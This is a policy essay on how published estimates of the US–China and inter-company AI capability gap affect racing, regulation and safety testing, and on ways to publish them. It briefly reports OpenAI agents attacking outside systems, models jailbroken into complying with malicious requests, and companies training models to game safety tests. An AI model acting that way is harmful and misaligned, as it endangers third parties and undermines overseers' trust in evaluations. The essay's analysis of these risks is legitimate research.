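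The index also leaves room for gaming. The institute advises companies on how to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort", and its advice to several of them begins with publishing a safety framework. Publishing one is useful if the company follows it, but a company that doesn't may still raise its grade without making anything safer. The panel appears to be aware of this, because it complains that existing frameworks lack measurable thresholds and truly independent audits.

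Researchers cannot clearly credit either index with a change in conduct, because there is no similar group of ungraded companies to compare with. Nine companies would be too few for a good experiment anyway. Researchers could instead compare indicators. If companies improved faster on practices that an index scores than on equally costly practices that it leaves out, the index would be a likely cause. That pattern would also suggest that companies were trying to raise their grades.

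### From conduct to capability

Governments and law schools pursued what the rankings measured, and sometimes only that. Any pressure a capability ranking puts on developers is therefore pressure to build more capable models. The ranking can still make officials and companies more accountable for their claims about the gap. But it gives developers no reason to be more careful, and a company that delays a model for safety tests will look worse in the ranking until it releases the model.

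A developer that games a ranking by tuning its models to well-known benchmarks diverts some of its effort into inflating a score, which produces nothing dangerous. But rivals who believe the inflated score may respond by trying to make their own models more capable.

Rankings probably have a weaker effect in AI than in business regulation. Few investors could compare company law in 150 countries, so they learned things from the Bank's ranking that they couldn't easily find out themselves. AI customers can try competing models in an afternoon, and they already reward the better one. Doing Business also received about two-thirds of media mentions among eight similar indexes, while AI developers and governments can choose among several estimates that disagree. Improving a ranking is also harder in AI, because a government needs chips and researchers to get a better model, whereas a minister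 can shorten a registration form in a few weeks.

The stakes in AI could make the effect stronger, however. A country loses little when its neighbour makes it easier to open a shop, and may even gain from it. Governments see advanced AI as a source of military power, so they may fear a rival's rise for reasons other than pride or foreign investment. A bad response could also do far more harm. Law schools that tried to raise their rank wasted money and turned away some deserving students, whereas an AI developer that hurries could release a system that hurts people everywhere.

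Law schools and finance ministries nearly always want to rank well, but an AI developer may not. A Chinese company that wants investors has reason to exaggerate its models' abilities, as DeepSeek perhaps did, but one that fears tighter American chip controls might prefer to seem further behind than it is. It could keep its best model private or release a weaker version. A publisher would then have to watch for understated abilities as well as inflated scores.

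## What followed the AI estimates of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, before CAISI had published anything about the gap, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and its maker's claims about it alarmed Washington and Wall Street. The Washington Times (2025) reported that investors sold shares in Nvidia and other American technology companies, and that Howard Lutnick, soon to be commerce secretary, accused DeepSeek of stealing American technology.

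CAISI's estimates first appeared that autumn. Politicians and commentators have often used such figures since, mostly to defend positions they already held. President Trump made the clearest change of schedule, and he mentioned the American lead without giving a number.

### CAISI's two DeepSeek reports

CAISI's first comparison, on 30 September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. NIST reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

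Lutnick credited Trump's AI Action Plan for the report and took the findings as proof of American dominance. In a post on X he added that "allowing our adversaries to control AI poses serious risks to our security". Tom's Hardware (2025), which quoted the post, pointed out that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's new V3.2. The Action Plan had called for such evaluations two months earlier, so the report carried out an existing policy. There is no sign that the report led to a new rule or budget.

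DeepSeek V4, released in late April 2026, caused much less alarm than R1 had. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), two fellows at the think tank put the American lead at about seven months. Chris McGuire thought this showed that export controls were working, and wanted to tighten them until the lead was "measured in years, not months". Jessica Brandt wanted sanctions on companies that copy American models through distillation. A third fellow, Michael Horowitz, agreed that America was ahead but said the size of the gap was the wrong question, because cheap models that are good enough may spread faster than the best ones.

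CAISI published its eight-month estimate on 1 May. Three weeks later, Trump made a decision and cited the lead over China as his reason.

### A review period cut from 90 days to 30

On 21 May Trump was due to sign an executive order under which companies could voluntarily give their most advanced models to security agencies for testing, up to 90 days before release. He called off the signing that day. He told reporters "We're leading China" and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that his decision followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced models.

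Trump signed a new version with a 30-day period on 2 June. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reported that Sacks called the change "a game changer" because companies could now comply "without delaying new model releases".

So a belief about who was ahead helped change a schedule, but CAISI's figure probably had little to do with it. Trump could have said the same whether the lead was three months or thirteen. Sacks also had objections that don't depend on China. He feared that a voluntary review would work like a licensing system, and that a later administration could make it compulsory.

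CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lead could have been useful here. If reviews had delayed every American release by their full length while Chinese developers carried on as before, a 90-day review would have cut that lead by three months and a 30-day review by one. Both figures are upper limits, since agencies can test a model while its developer is still testing it. Kahn's account of the lobbying includes no such calculation.

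Later in June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. The Wall Street Journal first reported the pause, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story. A letter about CAISI from the U.S. Senate (2026) cites both the Journal's story and the V4 Pro evaluation. The pause affected publication more directly than anything else that followed the May report, but the stated reason was the order, and nothing suggests that officials disliked the eight-month figure.

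### One index, three headlines

That spring, people in Washington who preferred to call the AI race a tie could cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), the index described the performance gap between US and Chinese models as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model 2.7 per cent ahead in March. The percentage comes from Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers.

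Other outlets reported Stanford's data under very different headlines. Wilkins (2026), in *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race*, relied on patents, publications and industrial robots, but acknowledged further down that the best American models still had an edge. SAN published *The US is winning the AI race*, though it described the two countries' best models as nearly indistinguishable to users. Wilkins gave American private investment as $258.9 billion, while Business Today gave $285.9 billion, so Wilkins seems to have swapped two digits.

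The coverage doesn't connect the index to any change in a budget, rule or schedule. The index's influence is hard to trace because it contains so many comparisons. A reader can learn from it that China leads in patents and America in investment without changing their view of who is ahead overall.

### Kimi K3 and the week before the assessment

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said America's "commanding lead" was gone. The Nasdaq fell 1.4 per cent, and MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reported that the model had worsened a sell-off already under way. By 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of copying an American model and suggested that the company had evaded the export controls on chips.

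All of this happened before UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, so the assessment can't have caused it. Most people relied on Moonshot's results and on Arena, where Kimi K3 had come first in a test of building web pages. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks" after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. (Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, as the article discloses.) Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also put the gap at "a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the gap was at least four months and probably six.

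Lutnick reportedly cited the joint assessment as proof of American dominance, much as he had used the first DeepSeek report. The assessment was weak evidence for that claim, because UK AISI and CAISI had run a preliminary set of hacking tests and drew no conclusion about mathematics, science or ordinary software work. They found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, but that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks and that it could compromise small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had initial access.

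Others cited the same assessment for different purposes. McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), said it put Kimi K3 about six months behind in hacking, and argued for cutting Chinese companies off from American computing power. UK AISI and CAISI had not given a lag in months, so that figure was presumably McGuire's own reading of their results. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, quoted the finding about safeguards in a letter to Lutnick. He wrote that China was "potentially only 3-6 months behind", a figure from another source, and asked why CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its findings on Chinese propaganda.

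The assessment did not end the alarm either. *China blows past America on AI* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article published on 27 July, acknowledged that the Commerce Department still put America ahead, but called it "clear" that China was closing the gap quickly. Two days later, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Lutnick that America led in the most advanced closed models but that recent Chinese progress "highlights alarming gaps". Cotton (2026) was worried about American companies relying on Chinese models, which can happen no matter how far behind those models are.

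The government did take or consider several measures that month. The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department was investigating Moonshot's use of chips and the administration was reportedly considering restrictions on foreign open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign companies, were "on the table", according to Thorbecke's *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for ‘Open’ AI*. But the accusations behind these measures were about how Moonshot had built its model, and whether Moonshot broke the law doesn't depend on whether Kimi K3 was three weeks or eight months behind.

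### Sacks at every distance

Sacks has described the gap in several ways and drawn nearly the same conclusion each time.

| When | How Sacks described the race | What he argued for |
|---|---|---|
| As Trump's AI adviser | China may be three to six months behind | Avoiding overly strict rules |
| January 2026 | America "could lose" | Fewer state AI laws |
| 8 June 2026 | America is "only six to nine months ahead" | No "FDA for AI" |
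| 17 July 2026 | Kimi K3 is "at or near the frontier" | No approval of models before release |
| About a week later | America "will continue to win" | Keeping regulation light |

The first estimate comes from TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. The White House later clarified that it covered only models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks was complaining about 1,200 state AI laws in January, more than three months before CAISI published its eight-month estimate. Sacks made the June statement, in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, six days after Trump signed the order. He said "every month counts" while arguing against a regulator that would approve AI models as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines.

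After Kimi K3 came out, Sacks wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" and that "this is how you lose the AI race", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). About a week later, he said that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop".

Sacks's statements can be read as consistent. He told Fox Business that there was "very little evidence" for an imminent AI catastrophe. Someone who believes that will see a safety rule as a burden with little benefit, which no lead would be large enough to justify. A short lead makes the rule look more burdensome, and a long one can be cited as proof that the existing policy works. But then the argument depends little on the estimate of the gap, so a better estimate wouldn't change it.

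### The same lead as room to slow down

In December 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* started from a lead of six to seven months, at the low end of Sacks's range, but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It argued that slowing down is "more compatible with sustaining the US lead" than many people think, because Chinese developers would have less to copy.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) accepts that the lead in research is only a few months and argues that it is the wrong advantage to protect. Parrack estimates that America has about nine times China's AI computing power, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. The company's advantage might make its research 1.9 times as fast, since doubling the number of experiments doesn't double the speed of discovery. The American company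 could therefore match its rival's pace with about 29 per cent of its computing power and spend the rest on safety, security or serving customers.

Parrack also points out that going fast causes delays of its own. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to forced pauses and a cancelled release after its agents attacked outside systems. If a steadier pace had prevented those incidents, it might not have slowed OpenAI down overall.

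Even near parity can support either side. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, agrees that China had "largely caught up", but adds that it did so under the most burdensome AI rules in the world. Since 2023 Chinese developers have had to test public models on thousands of sensitive questions, and a model must answer at least 90 per cent of them "correctly". Some companies waited months for approval. Sheehan argues that researchers, money and computing power matter far more than regulation, so a light American rule would probably do little harm to American competitiveness. Sheehan doesn't claim that China's rules helped it. However, China was following, so it could make up lost time by copying, which a leader can't do.

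Parrack assumes that slowing down would be good for safety, and Sacks assumes that the danger is exaggerated. They disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much delay a rule would cause, neither of which CAISI measures.

### Do the numbers matter?

Evidence beyond one man's record supports Qian's claim that numbers don't drive decisions. People in Washington combine the measured gap with beliefs about other factors, such as the talent and electricity needed to build a model and the sales and adoption that follow. An index of capability doesn't measure these factors, so it can't correct mistaken beliefs about them.

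Qian argues that people also mistake China's plans for achievements and a few striking cases for the general picture. Several well-known researchers have gone back to China, for instance, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. And a benchmark can't show how far ahead America *should* be, which is what people really want to know.

Sacks's record and the Washington Examiner's article both fit this well. Qian's main piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because China can be behind and still be "catching up". Epoch's longest measured lag was 14 months, in May 2024, and Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind at release, so some of the people who said that China was narrowing the gap were right.

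Opinion in Washington also appears to respond to how close a Chinese model is to the best American ones, at least in the first few days. R1 and Kimi K3, which seemed close, caused alarm, while V4, which DeepSeek itself placed three to six months behind, did not. But people judge closeness mainly by the developer's claims and the first leaderboards, and many have made up their minds by the time CAISI publishes.

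A rule can also make a decision depend on a lead, as Anthropic's policy on pausing does. Trump's cancelled signing is a looser example, since he gave the lead as his reason, but a lead of any size would have served. Axios also wrote that, before Kimi K3, policymakers "took comfort" in estimates like CAISI's. If so, the eight-month figure may have reduced the pressure to race for a while, as supporters of publication would hope. However, Axios didn't name any of these policymakers, and Sacks was certainly not one of them.

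### OpenAI's "code red"

The best-documented reaction by a developer to a rival's progress came in December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3 in mid-November. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025). He encouraged employees to work temporarily on the chatbot, and set up daily calls for those responsible for improving it.

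There are two obvious explanations. Gemini 3 had gone to the top of LMArena (now Arena) and other rankings, and Google was winning users. *OpenAI CEO declares “code red” as Gemini gains 200 million users* reports that the gain took three months, and People Matters' *Why did OpenAI declare ‘code red’* mentions declining traffic at OpenAI.

The memo suggests that Altman was worried about users. Search Engine Journal reported that he wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and more personal, and to answer a wider range of questions. A company trying only to regain first place on a mathematics benchmark would have chosen other priorities. If the three months of growth ended around the time of the memo, most of that growth probably also came before Gemini 3 existed, so that model's rankings can't have caused most of it.

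On the other hand, the timing suggests that Altman was reacting to the new model. Google had been gaining users for months, but he raised the alarm about two weeks after Gemini 3 came out. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, also made the effort sound more like a race in capability when he said on 9 December that a big part of it was pushing on "the rate at which we see improvement" in parts of the models, according to Fortune (2025).

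Both probably mattered, and they are hard to separate because LMArena's ranking consists of users' votes. OpenAI probably did not need anyone to publish a ranking, since it could test Gemini 3 on the day of release and watch its own traffic every hour. Google had declared its own code red three years earlier, when ChatGPT became popular, and Goldman (2025) describes the threat then as one to Google's search business, not to its ranking.

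The episode fits the models of patent races, in which a leader works harder when a rival catches up. The reported parts of the memo don't mention safety testing, so the episode is not evidence that near parity makes companies less careful. OpenAI may have tested less, or it may have moved people from other products and tested just as much.

### Telling a report from a release

No one can know what would have happened without these estimates, such as how Washington would have responded to Kimi K3 without the joint assessment. CAISI tends to publish soon after a model's release, about a week later for V4 and Kimi K3, so any change later that month could be a response to the release or to CAISI's estimate. When an official cites a figure, it may be a reason for the decision or just a convenient argument for it. Sacks's record suggests the second, but most officials leave less evidence of their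 reasons.

Share prices could help with the timing, because they are available by the minute. Suppose a report moves Nvidia's shares by 1 per cent on average, in a direction that researchers can predict from whether the estimate was higher or lower than investors expected. If the price normally varies by about 3 per cent a day, researchers would need around 70 reports for a good chance of detecting the effect. If they looked only at the hour after publication, they would need about a dozen, because less unrelated news arrives in an hour. CAISI published at least five evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026, so researchers would not have to wait long for a dozen. They would also have to ask investors beforehand what they expected, since a report that matches investors' expectations shouldn't move the price.

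An evaluator could learn more by choosing publication dates at random. For each new model, it would toss a coin to decide whether to publish its estimate in the first week after release or the fifth. Between those weeks, all the models would be out but only about half would have an official estimate, so researchers could compare the statements, letters and rules that followed. This would take years if the evaluator tested only a few models a year, and Epoch's figures would be available in the meantime. It would also be wrong to delay a warning that hospitals or banks needed.

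Researchers could test Qian's claim directly by showing each congressional staffer an American lead of three, eight or 14 months, chosen at random, and asking whether they would support a 90-day review before release. If Qian is right, support should hardly differ between the groups. About 170 people in each would be enough to detect a rise in support from 50 to 65 per cent between two groups. It would be worth first asking staffers how large a lead they would need to support the review.

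The best evidence on real decisions is in documents that outsiders rarely see. Dated drafts of Trump's order and the briefing papers behind them would show whether anyone brought up a figure before the 90 days became 30. For developers, the best evidence would be how many days each company spent testing each model for safety, alongside the dates of rivals' releases and of published estimates. If testing became shorter only when someone published a ranking after a rival's release, that would be the first direct support for the worry about publication. The same drop in testing after releases with no published ranking would suggest that rankings had little effect.

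## What to publish, to whom and when

Nobody has yet shown that a published estimate made a developer cut its safety testing. Evaluators still have to decide what to release every time a new model comes out, and some have written down how they decide.

### The evaluators' own rules

Epoch AI explained its publication policy in 2022 after a reader worried that its work on scaling (improving models by training them with more computing power and data) might make people more eager to build large models. The reader pointed out that The Economist had presented this work under the title "The blessings of scale". In the comments on *Announcing Epoch*, the institute's launch post, a member of staff replied that anyone at Epoch could object to a planned paper or blog post. Staff would then discuss the harm it might do, and Epoch wouldn't publish it if they concluded that the harm outweighed the benefit.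 If they couldn't agree, they asked trusted partners for advice. Epoch shared some unpublished work privately with selected people.

The staff member recalled three in-depth discussions of particular publications, none of which led to a substantive change. But at least three times, Epoch had dropped a project or cut information from an article to avoid drawing attention to a topic. Dropping a project before it starts has an advantage over withholding a finished estimate, because there is no result for outsiders to infer from the silence.

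The same person thought that writing about scaling was unlikely to make major companies invest much more, since they already had huge incentives. This looks even more plausible now. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*, AI companies reached annual revenues of tens of billions of dollars that year and were building individual data centres that cost similar amounts. A company with that much at stake will do its own research on scaling. But the argument doesn't cover governments and smaller investors, who learn more from outside research. It was also about scaling in general, and a report that a particular rival is two months behind may affect people differently.

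Epoch hasn't repeated the rule about harm in its more recent statements. In June 2025 its director wrote that Epoch was neutral on whether advancing AI would benefit society. It would take on projects whether they sped AI up or slowed it down, as long as their main purpose was public understanding. Epoch now promises to publish by default. Staff may still be able to object, but the stated test is now whether the work informs people. Epoch makes exceptions for some sensitive government work and writes private reports for clients. In 2025 it was considering testing models before release, but worried that non-disclosure agreements would stop it from sharing what it learned.

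The British institute AISI was much more secretive at first. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, said that it kept details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. It said it would publish selected results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national security information. Its first results, published that May, covered five models from "major labs". Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reports that the institute called the models red, purple, green, blue and yellow.

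The AI Security Institute (AISI) shared its results mainly with government and AI companies for its first two years, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It then decided that the public needed to see how fast AI was improving. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results from tests of more than 30 models, mostly without naming them, and leaves out the details of high-risk tasks. AISI wrote that it did not intend to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers", but it included an estimate, from outside data, that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones.

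AISI does name models in its later comparison on hacking, and reports that open-weight models now trail closed ones by less than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. So AISI has become more willing to compare models, at least those that anyone can download.

CAISI names the models in its reports on China and has given a single figure for the lag, but it doesn't seem to have published a general rule on what it withholds. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations with developers, some on unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified settings. One of their aims is to keep the government informed about international AI competition, but CAISI did not promise to tell the public what it finds.

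### A warning from people who build AI

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argue for far more testing, but warn that sharing the results could show a developer that it is falling behind and lead it to sacrifice safety to catch up. They also worry that results from before a release could alert competitors to a coming product and lead them to rush out their own. Leaving out general benchmarks wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a model that is good at dangerous tasks is usually good at others too.

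The 21 people who wrote the warning offer no evidence that any developer has reacted this way. For the theory, they cite a paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues, but that paper found openness safer in many races, though part of its mathematics appears to be wrong. The 21 included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Those employees were well placed to know how companies react to rivals, but their employers also had commercial reasons to keep results private. The Partnership on AI, a multistakeholder organisation, warns that companies may use publication rules to protect their intellectual property while claiming to act responsibly.

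Shevlane and colleagues suggest a rule for what developers should tell each other. A developer would promptly report important alignment problems, where a model doesn't behave as its makers intended. It would describe the training only in outline, unless the training method was causing the problem. It would also report when a model passed certain thresholds of dangerous ability, set high enough that the reports wouldn't reveal each small advance. Everything else could wait until release.

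### Eight forms of publication

The Partnership on AI's advice on publishing risky research includes releasing it in stages, waiting for a particular event, setting a release date in advance and sharing it only with trusted people. Most of these methods would also work for estimates of who is ahead. The table compares eight forms these estimates could take.

| Form | Decision it still serves | Pressure to race that it weakens | How outsiders could still learn the gap | Who loses oversight |
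|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Laws on pacing, export controls, defenders' planning | Only the pressure from false beliefs that a rival is close | They can read it | Nobody |
| A range instead of one figure | Laws and export controls, which need a rough size | Alarm over small changes in the gap | They can run public benchmarks and calculate their own figure | Critics, slightly, because a vague estimate is harder to prove wrong |
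| Fixed delay | Reviews of past policy | The rush just after a rival's release | They can test released models within days | Defenders, and anyone checking claims made in the meantime |
| Fixed schedule | Budgets, legislation, negotiations | Pressure from constantly changing rankings | They can consult private leaderboards between dates | The public, between dates |
| Absolute capability, no comparison | Defenders' planning, decisions about releasing a model | The wish to take first place | They can put two reports on the same test side by side | Voters who want to check a claim about the lead |
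| Capability beside safety standing | Choice of supplier, rules on testing | The temptation to cut safety, if a poor safety result costs customers | They can read the capability column alone | Nobody |
| Confidential reports to governments | Export controls, intelligence, advice before release | Reactions by rivals, investors and voters | Officials may leak or quote the parts that suit them | Most legislators, the press and the public |
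| Exchange between rival governments | Negotiating and checking an agreement | Each side's worst-case guesses about the other | Either government may publish what it receives | The public and legislators in both countries |

A publisher can combine these forms, for example by giving a range on a fixed schedule and sending the details to officials. The right combination depends on whether the estimate compares countries or companies.

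### The gap with China

Chinese developers already know roughly how their models compare with American ones. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek's own technical paper matched V4 to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. If an American agency withheld its estimate, it would therefore hide little from DeepSeek and would mostly be keeping the estimate from American legislators, investors and voters.

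A range would serve those readers better, but only if it accounts for how much the estimate depends on the choice of tests. The 28-point margin that CAISI gave for V4 Pro's score equals only about two weeks of progress, since American leaders gained about 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A range based on that margin would suggest far more precision than anyone has, because the choice of tests matters much more. Epoch's scores put V4 Pro between six and seven months behind, so "six to eight months" would have been a fairer summary of the independent evidence than "about 8 months".

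Politicians would presumably quote whichever end of a range suited them. But they already choose among different publishers' figures, and a single range would at least limit what they could claim without contradicting it. A range is less useful when the two sides are nearly level, because journalists would probably report "between zero and three months" as a tie.

Timing is harder to decide, but for China, official estimates should probably come out sooner than the models of innovation contests suggest. Those models support a silent period. But the average gap between the two countries has been fairly steady, so a delay would hide little from either government, since a six-month-old figure would be nearly as informative as a new one. A delay would also leave people to rely on developers' own claims and leaderboards in the first weeks after a release, as happened in the week before the official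 assessment of Kimi K3.

An agency could avoid timing its estimates to suit a politician by committing to a schedule in advance. It could promise to publish a first estimate, with a wide range, ten days after the release of any Chinese model that scores above a stated level on a public test, and a fuller one two months later, whatever it found. The promise would also make interference easier to see. When officials told CAISI to pause its reports in June 2026, the public had to learn about it from the press. If CAISI had set a public deadline, anyone could have seen that the report was late.

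Ten days may be too short for a good test of long tasks, and an early mistake would be hard to take back. The agency could start with the tests it has already run on the American models and say plainly which fields it hasn't covered.

### Ranking the companies

A delay would have much more effect on a ranking of companies. On Epoch's index, the leader changed nine times in the 39 months from March 2023 to June 2026. If changes came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one new leader would be 50 per cent within three months and 75 per cent within six. A six-month-old ranking would therefore give a company little reason to hurry. The delay would harm few public decisions, because a legislator rarely needs to know whether OpenAI or Anthropic is ahead this month.

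Artificial Analysis and Arena already rank released models, and companies can test each other's products themselves, so they would hardly notice if CAISI or AISI delayed its own ranking of those models. An official tester can only really keep them from learning how good a rival's unreleased model is. The warning from Shevlane and colleagues is most convincing for unreleased models, which are also the ones the public is least able to assess for itself.

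Pseudonyms are a poor answer because they give rivals most of the information that might make them race, but give very little to the people who are supposed to oversee them. If a tester publishes scores for five models under colour names and gives each company its own results in private, every company can find its colour and see that it is, say, third of five. But the public can't hold any company responsible for its result, because it doesn't know which colour is which. AISI's charts of the best result so far may also reveal more than they seem to, since a reader who knows when each model came out can often guess which one caused a rise.

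Reporting only when a model passes a set threshold works better than publishing a continuously updated index. Suppose a tester announces only that a model can now carry out a certain kind of attack on a company network. If the leader passes this threshold in January and a follower passes it in August, then in May other people know only that the follower is at least four months behind. They learn that the lag was seven months in August, when the follower has reached the level the leader reached in January. A continuously updated index would have shown the follower's progress towards that level throughout.

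With several companies, the tester could also leave out the name. A developer that hears that one of five companies has passed the threshold, and knows that it wasn't the one, still has four possibilities. (With only two rivals, as in a contest between the United States and China, leaving out the name hides nothing.)

The announcement would still reveal that the threshold can be reached, and a tester can't warn anyone without revealing this. It may be the most useful thing a competitor could learn. Shevlane and colleagues recall the idea that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible.

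When outsiders are in danger, the warning has to come first. A hospital has four to seven months to prepare, and a six-month delay would use up most or all of that time. Instead of a ranking, the hospital could use a statement like one in AISI's summary of its trends report, that models now complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time, up from 9 per cent in late 2023. Details that might help an attacker could go to a smaller group. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* takes this approach to tests of biological ability, because more disclosure makes results easier to trust and replicate but may draw attention to something dangerous.

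Tests on released models can become comparisons even if nobody intended it. If CAISI had reported in April that GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent of its hacking puzzles, and in May that V4 Pro solved 32 per cent, readers could easily have compared the two. A publisher that wants to avoid ranking companies has to report only whether a model passes a threshold, or keep changing the test. Changing the test would make it much harder to see progress over time.

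### Adding a column for safety

Publishing a safety result beside each capability score could give a company some credit with customers for the time it spends on safety. Some safety work is measurable, such as making it harder to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to comply with a wide range of harmful requests. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that an expert needed about 40 times as much effort to find one for the second model.

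The publisher should keep the capability and safety results separate. If it averaged them, a company could make up for weaker safeguards by building a more capable model, which the safety column is meant to discourage.

Even a separate column could mislead. A company might train its model to pass the safety tests without making it safer in other situations, which Shevlane and colleagues compare to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. They suggest keeping some tests private, but outsiders can't check private tests for bias. AISI says it doesn't aim to declare any system "safe", but a good mark on a chart could easily give the impression that a system is.

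A rule on testing time might do more. Shevlane and colleagues raise the possibility of a minimum period for tests before release. If every leading company had to test for at least 30 days, none could respond to a report of a near-tie by stopping after ten. Companies could still test less thoroughly within the 30 days, but publication would be less dangerous than when each company sets its own testing time.

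### Trading results with a rival government

Governments that trust each other already exchange results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a memorandum of understanding with its American counterpart, and the two had begun to set up joint testing by the time AISI published *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. AISI also shares its findings with national security partners and international counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

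Doing the same with China would be much harder. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compare four areas of technical work and judge evaluations harder to share than verification methods (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Verification only confirms a claim that one side has already made, whereas an evaluation is meant to discover something about a model, and that discovery may help the rival. Tests of a model's ability to help with weapons can also reveal secrets about the weapons.

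One suggested precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. The treaty fixes the sensors' resolution in advance, and the country being observed can inspect the aircraft before it takes off. In an AI equivalent, two governments might agree on thresholds for a few dangerous abilities and how to test for them. Each would then let the other confirm whether its best unreleased model has passed those thresholds, without handing over the model or its scores.

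Such an exchange would be useful mainly for unreleased models, since each side can test many of the other's public ones without permission. It could also correct the worst-case guesses that make the side that is ahead hurry. But either government could present a weaker model and hide its best one, and testing the weaker model would not reveal the hidden one. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a partner could put a back door into jointly built verification tools and use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

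The public and most legislators would have to rely on what their governments chose to tell them about the results. An American developer that let CAISI test an unreleased model to improve its security might also object to Beijing learning what the model can do. Developers give CAISI access voluntarily, so if an exchange made them stop cooperating, the American government could know less about its own industry in return for knowing a little more about China's. That seems a good reason to ask for the developers' consent before negotiating anything.

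### Who would check the claims?

If estimates were restricted, officials would still announce that America dominates or that it is about to lose, and companies would still publish flattering tables of their own results. Without CAISI's report, fewer people would have had a reason to doubt DeepSeek's results for V4 Pro. The strongest objection to restriction is that it could cause the racing it is meant to prevent, because rivals could react to rumours that nobody is allowed to correct.

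One reply is that an independent auditor could check such claims confidentially. A company that claimed to be six months ahead would give the auditor access to its unreleased models, and the auditor would publish only whether the claim was right. Some of the necessary technology is under development. CAISI (2026) has an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for computing across organisations, to study how to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential. Bucknall and colleagues also describe research on *verifiable* audits, whose results other people can confirm.

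An auditor that answers only yes or no can still reveal the exact size of a lead. Suppose the lead is a whole number of months from zero to 15. Someone could find it with four questions, by first asking whether it is at least eight and then halving the remaining possibilities each time. The auditor would therefore have to ignore hypothetical questions and rule only on claims that a company or official had made in public. It could also limit itself to claims that were wrong by, say, three months or more.

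Such an audit would miss many of the claims that influence policy. "Neck and neck" has no number in it, and "every month counts" is an opinion about what the number means. An audit also wouldn't address false beliefs that don't come from a specific claim. Published estimates can correct those beliefs, at least among people willing to change their minds.

The auditor would also need protection from the people it checks. A government that can tell CAISI to stop publishing could also tell an auditor to stop auditing, or appoint a friendly one. At the World Bank, staff complaints exposed the altered rankings, and the staff could compare the published figures with the data they had collected. If the auditor published only a verdict, an employee who suspected a problem would have less evidence. One safeguard would be to publish the full results after a fixed period, perhaps two years, when they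 could no longer help a competitor but could still reveal that an auditor had lied.

Confidential auditing is therefore a reasonable answer for unreleased models, because without it the public usually gets no check on them. It is a weak argument for restricting estimates of released models, because other researchers can rerun public benchmarks on those and debate the results openly. Epoch's scores, for example, let researchers debate CAISI's claim about China.
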